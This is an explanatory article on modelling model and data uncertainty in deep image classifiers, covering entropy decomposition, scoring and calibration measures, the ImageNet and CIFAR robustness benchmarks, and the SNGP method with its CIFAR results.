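# Modelling model uncertainty and data uncertainty together in deep image classifiers, and what it does for out-of-distribution robustness

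## What are model uncertainty and data uncertainty, and how is a classifier tested on unfamiliar images?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The standard collection of examples, ImageNet, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes of animals, objects and scenes. The network also gives a probability for its answer, which matters nearly as much as the answer itself when the classifier is used in a hospital or a car. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a person may not question a wrong class reported at 95% confidence, but a high reported uncertainty gives them the chance to step in.

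A classifier can be unsure because an image is unlike anything in its training data, which is called model uncertainty, or because the right label is unclear even to a person looking at the image, which is called data uncertainty. Researchers have mostly built separate methods for each. In *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) modelled both kinds in a single network, HetSNGP, and expected it to do best when images differ from the training data and the labels are also noisy.

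The machinery underneath is simple. The last layer of the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving the logits keeps cat first but lowers its probability to 0.63, because the predicted class depends only on the order of the logits, while the confidence depends on the distances between them. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these" and would divide the probability for a photograph of a teapot among cat, dog and rabbit.

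Suppose a training set has thousands of photographs of house cats but only three of snow leopards, and the network is then shown a fourth snow leopard. Many settings of the network's weights fit the training photographs about equally well but give different predictions for the new one, because three examples do little to constrain them. This kind of uncertainty is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Training on a few hundred more photographs of snow leopards would remove most of it.

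The second picture shows a small brown terrier with its head in a hedge. It could be a Norwich terrier, which has pricked ears, or a Norfolk terrier, which has folded ones, but the hedge hides its ears. Annotators have to guess, and their labels for such pictures split, say, 60 to 40. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Training on a million more such pictures, labelled by the same annotators, would let the network learn the split very precisely but would not remove it. Similar ambiguity arises in ImageNet, whose classes include 100 dog breeds, many of them hard for human labellers to tell apart (Fortuin et al.).

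The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than deep learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to the philosophy of probability, where Hacking in 1975 distinguished the stable frequency of an event from a degree of belief. Risk analysts later used them for the uncertainty of models, and machine-learning researchers adopted them from about 2014. Later surveys usually refer to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) for an introduction.

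Researchers don't always use these terms in the same way. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), physicists and machine-learning researchers differ over what "model" means and what exactly is uncertain. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the network's parameters after training. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the class of models and the features available. In the terrier example, another photograph showing the ears would settle the breed, so the doubt is irreducible only for a classifier that must decide from the original photograph. The definitions that work for image classifiers are therefore relative. Model uncertainty is the part that more relevant data would reduce, and data uncertainty is the part that more data of the same kind would not.

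### Splitting the doubt with entropy

To put numbers on the distinction, researchers mostly use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all $K$ classes are equally likely, at $\log_2 K$ bits, which is one bit for two classes and about ten bits for ImageNet's thousand.

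A single network gives one set of probabilities and hence one entropy, with nothing in it to show where the doubt comes from. The split needs several plausible models. Call their weights $w$, let $p_w$ be the probabilities from the model with weights $w$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities over the models. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[H(p_w)\right]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

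The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. The second is the mutual information between the label $y$ and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is correct. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities.

The rows below show an example with two models and two classes. In both rows, the averaged prediction is 50/50, so the total entropy is one bit.

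| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bit |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1.00 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |

The upper row is the terrier, where each model's prediction is uncertain and the predictions agree. The lower row is closer to the snow leopard, where each model's prediction is nearly certain but the predictions conflict. Anyone who saw only the average would treat the two pictures alike. A company that pays annotators to label the pictures with the highest total entropy will therefore buy many labels for terriers in hedges, from which the network has nothing left to learn.

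*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the identity as a classical result of information theory and lists Houlsby and colleagues (2011) among the first to apply it in machine learning. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg and colleagues worked it out for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. They used it to choose training examples and to separate kinds of risk in reinforcement learning. The equation always holds mathematically, but researchers dispute whether its two terms track the two uncertainties in real networks.

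### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Model uncertainty should be highest on images from outside the training distribution, called out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Fortuin and colleagues reserve the term for images that the process behind the training data could not plausibly have produced, which excludes images that are merely unlikely. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. A cartoon of a cat is OOD because it isn't a photograph, although "cat" is still the correct label. A photograph of a rabbit is also OOD, but neither of the classifier's labels is correct for it.

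The classifier should treat the two pictures differently. It should assign the cartoon to the correct class, perhaps with somewhat lower confidence, which is called OOD generalisation. It should flag the rabbit, which is called OOD detection. A system that rejected every unfamiliar image would detect rabbits very well but would never classify the cartoons.

Papers use "OOD" for both tasks, sometimes in the same paper. In Fortuin and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the "near-OOD" pictures come from a different dataset, CIFAR-10, and the network has to flag them. In their ImageNet experiment, the "near-OOD" pictures are damaged ImageNet photographs, and the network has to classify them. A claim that a method "improves OOD performance" therefore means little unless the reader knows which task the network was given and how it was scored.

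### Scoring answers and confidence

Accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable class is correct. It does not measure confidence, so halving all the logits, as in the cat example, changes every probability but leaves accuracy unchanged.

The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, looks at the probability that the network gave to the true class $y_i$ of each picture $x_i$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

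The negative log-likelihood (NLL) for an image is 0.11 if the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over all classes has an NLL of 4.6 with 100 classes, 5.3 with 200 and 6.9 with 1,000. A network with a higher NLL than this does worse on this measure than one that treats every class as equally likely.

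Calibration is a different matter. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, put it in one example: a calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time on the pictures to which it gives 70% confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a classifier is from that. One sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, compares the average confidence in each bin $B_b$ with the accuracy in it, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ pictures:

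$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{confidence}(B_b)\bigr|$$

ECE depends on the choice of bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, so small differences in ECE between papers deserve little trust. A worse problem is that a method "may be well calibrated yet uninformative", in their words, and such a method is easy to build.

On a test set with 100 classes and equally many pictures in each, a model that has learned nothing can have a better ECE than one that is usually right. Suppose model A gives every class 1% on every picture. Its confidence is 1%, and whichever class it names, it is right 1% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B gets 80% of the pictures right but always puts 90% on its chosen class and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining 99. Its ECE is 0.10, which is worse than model A's, but its NLL is much better, at 1.46 against 4.61.

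This is no accident of the numbers. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Suppose that 70% of all the pictures that look just like this terrier show a Norwich terrier. A classifier that reports 0.7 pays 0.61 on average. Reporting a timid 0.5 costs 0.69 and reporting a bold 0.9 costs 0.76. In general, if $q$ stands for the true frequencies of the labels and $p$ for the report,

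$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\ln p_y\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the entropy $H(q)$ is now in natural logarithms. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the report equals the truth and positive otherwise. Model A pays through this term for everything it failed to learn. The entropy $H(q)$ is the data uncertainty of the labels themselves, and no classifier can get below it on average, however large it is.

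Gillis and Trappenberg, following earlier experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, warn that a classifier's calibration on images from the training distribution is a weak predictor of its behaviour under distribution shift. All these quantities are therefore measured again on altered images.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs other measures, because a photograph of a rabbit has no correct label if the classifier has no rabbit class. The detector gives each picture an uncertainty score, such as one minus the top softmax probability, which is ideally higher for OOD pictures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD picture gets a higher score than a random picture from the training distribution, so guessing gives 0.5. If three ordinary pictures score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD pictures score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD picture has the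 higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

The AUROC covers all thresholds at once, but a user has to pick one. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. In this convention, which Fortuin and colleagues follow, "positive" means in-distribution. A lower FPR95 is better, and guessing gives 0.95. The two measures can give different impressions of the same detector. If a fifth of the OOD images are indistinguishable from in-distribution ones and the detector separates the rest perfectly, the AUROC is a high 0.90, but the detector still accepts 19% of the OOD images.

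### Damaged photographs: ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs with a program. They chose 15 kinds of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
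- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each kind of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the 50,000 validation photographs. Many of these corruptions also occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and zoom blur can appear when the camera moves quickly towards the object. Where possible, the program varies the corruption between photographs, so that no two have the same fog. Each corrupted photograph keeps its original label. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because a network can learn to handle a particular kind of noise without becoming more robust in general.

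The original score, the mean corruption error, compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. For each kind of corruption, the network's error rates over the five severities are added up and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, and the resulting ratios are averaged over the 15 kinds. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty, since fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, ResNet-50, a widely used network of 50 layers, makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). Its advantage is smaller on corrupted photographs, where its mean corruption error of 76.7 means that it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on average.

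Later papers often report plain accuracy instead of scaling errors by AlexNet's. Fortuin and colleagues do this, as does *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which averages accuracy over 19 corruptions, the original 15 and four extra ones. Comparing ImageNet-C figures across papers therefore requires checking which measure each one uses.

CIFAR-100-C applies the same 15 corruptions at five severities to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-100, each 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues average the error on it without dividing by AlexNet's error. Their method, AugMix, mixes several randomly altered copies of each training picture and trains the network to give similar answers for all of them. Averaged over four architectures, it cut the error on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded the benchmark's corruptions from the training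 alterations. The gain of 17 percentage points is a useful comparison for methods that model the two uncertainties, because AugMix changes the training pictures and the loss and has no separate model of either uncertainty.

### New photographs and drawings: ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R

ImageNet-V2 consists of new, undamaged photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected them for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test whether classifiers had become good at ImageNet or only at its much-used test pictures. Following the original procedure, they searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, select the ones that showed the class in question. From the candidates they drew 10,000 pictures, ten per class.

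Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If repeated use of the old pictures had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost their lead on the new ones, but they kept it. Recht and colleagues instead suspected the way the pictures were selected. The share of workers who select a picture is a rough measure of how clearly it shows its class, and accuracy was very sensitive to this share. On the version of the new set that matched the original most closely on this measure, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old pictures. On the version made up of the ten most-selected pictures of each class, it was 2.1 points higher.

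A year later Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in that matching. After remeasuring the selection rates and correcting for the bias, they attributed all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop to it. The remaining shift is mild. ImageNet-V2 hardly counts as OOD by Fortuin and colleagues' definition, because Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the process behind the training data as closely as possible. It is better read as a test on slightly harder images of the familiar kind.

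ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) is a large collection of images like the cartoon cat. Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to accept only photographs. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, origami figures, tattoos, toys and embroideries. Most come from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that fitted the class, and graduate students checked them again. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Because a line drawing preserves an object's shape but not its texture, Hendrycks and colleagues take the result as support for the view that such networks rely heavily on texture.

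### Photographs that classifiers get wrong: ImageNet-A

The A in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", and the word misleads. In most of the literature an adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, by computing a small change to the pixels that makes one particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the difference between this and ordinary damage as a difference between a worst case and an average. For a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with label $y$, corruptions $c$ and pixel changes $\delta$ no larger than a budget $b$, the two quantities are

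$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P\bigl(f(x+\delta) = y\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[P\bigl(f(c(x)) = y\bigr)\bigr]$$

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by searching through a very large number of real photographs and keeping the ones on which a classifier fails. They altered no pixels, so "adversarially hard" here refers to how the images were selected. ImageNet-A does not measure model uncertainty or data uncertainty.

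ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The candidates were downloaded from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and found through users' labels and tags. Two ResNet-50 networks then classified ten crops of each photograph. A photograph was discarded if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far too common, so each confusion was limited to 15 photographs. Finally, people chose clear, valid pictures that showed a single class. For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs were downloaded, 8,925 remained after the networks' filtering, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the dataset.

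People can still classify most of these images. Hendrycks and colleagues put their graduate students' accuracy at about 90%, though these students had memorised the list of classes, so other people would presumably score lower. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, gets about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. The filtered images evidently expose weaknesses that many networks share. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of the errors to backgrounds. For example, a network labels a photograph of a feeder as a hummingbird, and leafy branches as a capuchin monkey.

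The filter also explains why a ResNet-50 has near-zero accuracy and a high NLL on ImageNet-A. Under the 15% rule, the filtering networks have an NLL of at least 1.9 on every remaining photograph. Because accuracy starts near zero, small absolute gains can look enormous as ratios. Any single photograph in the set might have appeared in ImageNet, so it is not obviously OOD in the strict sense, but the collection as a whole could not have, because all the easy pictures were removed.

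The same work includes ImageNet-O, a companion set for testing out-of-distribution detection. Its 2,000 pictures belong to none of the thousand ImageNet classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept them because a ResNet-50 assigned them to one of those classes with high confidence. For instance, a Tyrannosaurus resembles a triceratops, which is one of the classes. The researchers advise against using the set for models trained on the larger ImageNet-22K, because the pictures come from that dataset and the task becomes trivial.

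ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that mistaking one for another would be an egregious error. Both papers give the Norwich and Norfolk terriers as an example of the kind of confusion they wanted to avoid. Fortuin and colleagues expect modelling label noise to help on the shifted ImageNet sets because these keep the noisy labels of the original. That is true of ImageNet-C, which uses the same photographs and labels, and probably of ImageNet-V2, which covers all 1,000 classes. But the choice of classes for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R removes most of the doubtful labels from the test images and leaves them only in the training data, so any benefit from modelling them would have to come from what the network learned during training.

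## How can a single network tell that an image is far from its training data?

An ordinary classifier does not measure how far an image is from its training data. Its hidden layers turn the image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called features, and its output layer computes the logit of class $k$ as a weighted sum of them, $h(x)^\top \beta_k$. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. This difference is zero on the decision boundary, where the classifier gives both classes the same probability, and its size grows with distance from the boundary.

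Suppose a classifier uses two features, and the cat logit minus the dog logit equals the first feature. The training cats lie near (2, 0) and the training dogs near (−2, 0). An image at (2, 0) gets a probability of 88% for cat. An image at (10, 0), far beyond every training cat, gets 99.995%. An image at (2, 100), also far from the training data, gets 88% because the second feature does not affect the logit difference.

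*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named the missing property distance awareness, meaning that a model's uncertainty should grow as an input moves away from the training data. The paper introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which changes the hidden layers and the output layer of a single network to give it this property. HetSNGP uses SNGP to handle model uncertainty. The journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), extended the theory and added tests on ImageNet.

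### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a game between the classifier and an opponent called nature. The classifier can learn the true label probabilities inside the training domain, but the training data don't constrain the labels outside it, so nature picks the ones that give the classifier the worst score. The classifier should use the minimax strategy, which is to choose the probabilities whose worst case is least bad.

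Take the three-class example again, with 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for rabbit, but on an unfamiliar image. Nature makes the image a rabbit, and the classifier's NLL is 3.2. Whatever the classifier reports, at least one of the three classes has a probability of a third or less, so nature can always inflict a loss of at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Only a report of one third for each class keeps the loss that low. Liu and colleagues prove the general result for a family of proper scoring rules that includes the log score behind the NLL and the Brier score, which squares the errors in the probabilities. With $K$ classes, the best strategy is

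$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\,P(x \in \text{domain}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(x \notin \text{domain})$$

The classifier should rely on what it has learned to the extent that the image belongs to the training domain, and otherwise assign all classes equal probability.

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues state their assumptions that nature is adversarial and that the classes are so distinct that every confusion is serious. The first assumption rarely holds. Their example of a serious confusion is a cancer classifier given a patient with a different cancer that needs completely different treatment. They also give an example where the assumptions fail. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks. If a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 receives a pickup truck, "truck" is a sensible answer, and assigning 10% to each of the ten classes loses that information.

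The same problem arises for most damaged photographs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a plain ResNet-50 still classifies 40.5% of the ImageNet-C images correctly, with an NLL of 3.21. The minimax answer, a uniform prediction, would be right 0.1% of the time and have an NLL of 6.9, far worse than the overconfident classifier it was meant to improve on. It suits OOD detection better, where none of the labels is correct. But the derivation assumes that every image has one of the $K$ labels, even outside the domain, so it doesn't cover the photograph of a rabbit shown to a cat-and-dog classifier.

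### From the training domain to distance

The formula uses the probability that an image belongs to the training domain. Liu and colleagues infer that a good classifier must have some measure of the distance between the image and the training data. The theorem does not cover this step, which is an informal argument. They define a model as distance-aware if some summary of its uncertainty, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

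$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{train}})\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training inputs and $v$ is a monotonic function, so that more distance means more uncertainty.

If half the training data lie at −10 on a line and half at 10, the empty midpoint and the training points all have an average distance of 10 from the data. Taken literally, the definition would therefore allow no extra uncertainty in the gap. The model that Liu and colleagues build on can be more uncertain there, because its uncertainty depends on the nearest training points.

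That model is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before training, the logit at each point is a random number with mean zero, and a kernel determines how strongly the logits at two points are correlated. Liu and colleagues use the radial basis function kernel:

$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - h'\|^2\right)$$

Training on one point reduces the variance of the logit nearby but has almost no effect far away. If the observation at that point has no noise, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.63 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at 2 and 0.9999 at 3. The mean logit returns towards zero over the same range. With high variance and a mean near zero for every class, the prediction approaches the uniform distribution, which is the best choice under the minimax argument.

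Gaussian processes generalise poorly on raw pixels because the usual kernels cannot adapt to the structure of high-dimensional data. SNGP therefore applies a Gaussian process to a deep network's features. The output layer then depends on distances between features, which are useful only if they correspond to distances between images.

Ordinary training does not ensure that images far from the training data get features far from those of the training images. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may need little more than the shape of the muzzle, and it can discard the rest. If a rabbit's muzzle resembles a cat's, the rabbit's features may then be so close to those of cats that no output layer can tell them apart. Researchers call this feature collapse, and it is the subject of *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort et al.,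 2021).

A related weakness appears in regression networks whose last layer is a Bayesian linear regression on learned features. Lorsung (2021) found in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* that the usual training can make these networks drastically underestimate their uncertainty where data are scarce, including in gaps between groups of training points. A Bayesian output layer therefore does not guarantee sensible uncertainty if the features are trained only to fit the data.

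### Hidden layers that limit distortion

SNGP's protection against feature collapse is a two-sided limit on how far the hidden layers can distort distances. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and positive constants $L_1 < L_2$, Liu and colleagues want

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The lower limit keeps different images from having the same features, and the upper limit keeps a trivial change, such as faint noise, from altering the features much.

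Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, make this easier. Each block adds a correction to its own input, so that $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$. Suppose the correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha$, meaning that the corrections to two inputs differ by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between those inputs. Two inputs one unit apart then leave the block at least $1 - \alpha$ and at most $1 + \alpha$ apart. Over $L - 1$ blocks the factors multiply:

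$$L_1 = (1 - \alpha)^{L-1}, \qquad L_2 = (1 + \alpha)^{L-1}$$

The product becomes loose very quickly. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and twelve blocks, so $L = 13$, two images one unit apart can end up anywhere between 0.00024 and 130 units apart:

| $\alpha$ | Smallest distance after 12 blocks | Largest distance | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 530,000 |
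| 0.9 | 0.000000000001 | 2,200 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

For $\alpha = 0.5$, two pairs of images that are equally far apart could have feature distances that differ by a factor of half a million. The guarantee therefore rules out little beyond complete collapse. This is the worst case, and a trained network may distort distances much less. A smaller $\alpha$ would tighten the bound, but it also pushes each block towards copying its input unchanged, which limits what the network can learn.

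SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit $\alpha$. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch any input. After each training step, a short calculation called power iteration estimates this norm, $\hat\lambda$. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound $c$, the program multiplies the matrix by $c / \hat\lambda$. For example, if $c = 0.95$ and the estimate is 1.9, it halves every weight. One power iteration per step was enough in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the method adds little computation.

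In the image experiments, however, Liu and colleagues set $c$ to 6. The proposition behind the two-sided bound requires $\alpha$ to be at most 1, and the lower limit is already zero at 1, so the proposition guarantees nothing at 6. They explain that convolutional layers need a larger bound to keep their accuracy, probably because the method controls the true norm of a convolution only imprecisely and because other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, also rescale the layers. They recommend the smallest $c$ that preserves the original accuracy.

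The proposition also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the image, while real classifiers compress a photograph into far fewer. Liu and colleagues accept this and call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable", since a classifier has to ignore some differences between images to generalise. For image classifiers, the method is therefore a plausible heuristic, and the proposition applies only to a stricter version of it.

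### An output layer that measures distance

An exact Gaussian process needs the kernel value for every pair of training images. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs that makes a matrix of about 1.4 trillion entries, which the computer would then have to invert. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features, an approximation that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2008. It passes the features $h(x)$ through one more layer:

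$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\;\cos\bigl(W h(x) + b\bigr)$$

At the start of training, the program draws the entries of $W$ from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and never changes them again. In the image experiments $D$ is 1,024. For two images, the product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum. The random shifts $b$ make the second part average out to zero, and the normal distribution of $W$ makes the first part average out to the kernel. Hence

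$$\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x') \approx \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2\right)$$

The logit of class $k$ is then $\Phi(x)^\top \beta_k$, a weighted sum as in an ordinary classifier, and the network can learn $\beta_k$ and its hidden layers together by the usual method. A cosine never exceeds one, so the logits can no longer grow without limit as they did for the picture at (10, 0). But cosines repeat, and in a one-dimensional test Liu and colleagues found small periodic ripples in the predictions that an exact Gaussian process did not produce.

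There remains the question of how certain the weights $\beta$ are. The Laplace approximation answers it by fitting a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises on either side. With a standard normal prior and two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

$$\hat\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \Phi_i \Phi_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \hat p_i (1 - \hat p_i)$$

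Here $\Phi_i$ stands for the random features of training image $i$, and $\hat p_i$ for its predicted probability. Each training image adds precision in the direction of its own features. The variance of the logit for a new image is

$$\text{var}(x) = \Phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma\, \Phi(x)$$

Suppose 396 training images all have the same $\Phi$, of length one, and a predicted probability of 0.5. Each adds 0.25 to the precision in that direction, for a total of 99, so the variance there falls from 1 to 0.01. An image whose $\Phi$ is at right angles to theirs keeps a variance of 1. If the network is instead 99% sure of each of the 396 images, they add only 3.9 in total, and the variance falls only to 0.20. Training images therefore reduce the variance near them more slowly when the network fits them very confidently. This is awkward for deep classifiers, which commonly end training with a very confident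 fit to nearly all of their training images.

The program calculates the precision matrix only in the last pass through the training data. For CIFAR it uses the exact sum, and for ImageNet a moving average. A separate matrix for each of 1,000 classes would be too expensive, so on large tasks SNGP uses a single matrix for all of them and puts the highest class probability in place of $\hat p_i$. Every class then has the same variance for a given image. In the experiments SNGP converts the logits $u(x)$ and this variance into probabilities with a formula known as the mean-field approximation:

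$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{u(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\text{var}(x)}}\right)$$

A variance of about 7.6 halves the logits. In the earlier example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, this would lower the probability of cat from 0.84 to 0.63. Cat stays first because all the logits shrink by the same factor. The variance can therefore lower SNGP's confidence on an unfamiliar image, but it cannot change the predicted class. Any gain in accuracy must come from how the new layers alter training.

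The results also depend on the kernel amplitude $\sigma$, which scales the variance for all images at once. Liu and colleagues choose it by minimising the NLL on held-out images from the training distribution. They observe that it works much like temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by one fitted number.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Liu and colleagues first tried SNGP on two-dimensional toy data, where one can plot the confidence at every point. In one test, the two classes formed interlocking half-moons of 500 points each. A 12-layer SNGP was uncertain everywhere away from the moons, much like an exact Gaussian process, and it needed both of its parts to achieve this. Without spectral normalisation, the same network was still confident in places far from the data, and so was an ensemble of ten ordinary networks.

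The results are different on photographs. Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, a residual network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They also trained versions with only one of SNGP's two changes. For every version, the OOD score was one minus the top softmax probability. The table gives the averages for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from either SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, or CIFAR-10.

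| Network | Accuracy, clean / corrupted | ECE, clean / corrupted | NLL, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.4% / 55.0% | 0.107 / 0.258 | 2.66 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% / 55.0% | 0.111 / 0.268 | 2.73 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 80.3% / 55.3% | 0.034 / 0.059 | 1.92 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 80.3% / 55.3% | 0.030 / 0.060 | 1.92 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

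SNGP mainly improves calibration. On corrupted images, it reduces the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy (the expected calibration error, or ECE) from 26 percentage points to 6, while accuracy barely changes. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered copies of each picture, raised the plain network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images to 66.4%, with an ECE of 13.1 points. Adding SNGP to AugMix lowered the ECE to 6.4 points at the same accuracy, so the combination kept AugMix's accuracy gain and improved calibration.

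SNGP improves OOD detection most when the new images are very different from the training data. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rises from 0.799 to 0.846, though it varies by about 0.02 between seeds. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rises only from 0.795 to 0.798. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 are used to detect CIFAR-100 images, the gain is only a little larger, from 0.893 to 0.902. Both collections show everyday objects and animals, and distance from the training data evidently does little to separate them.

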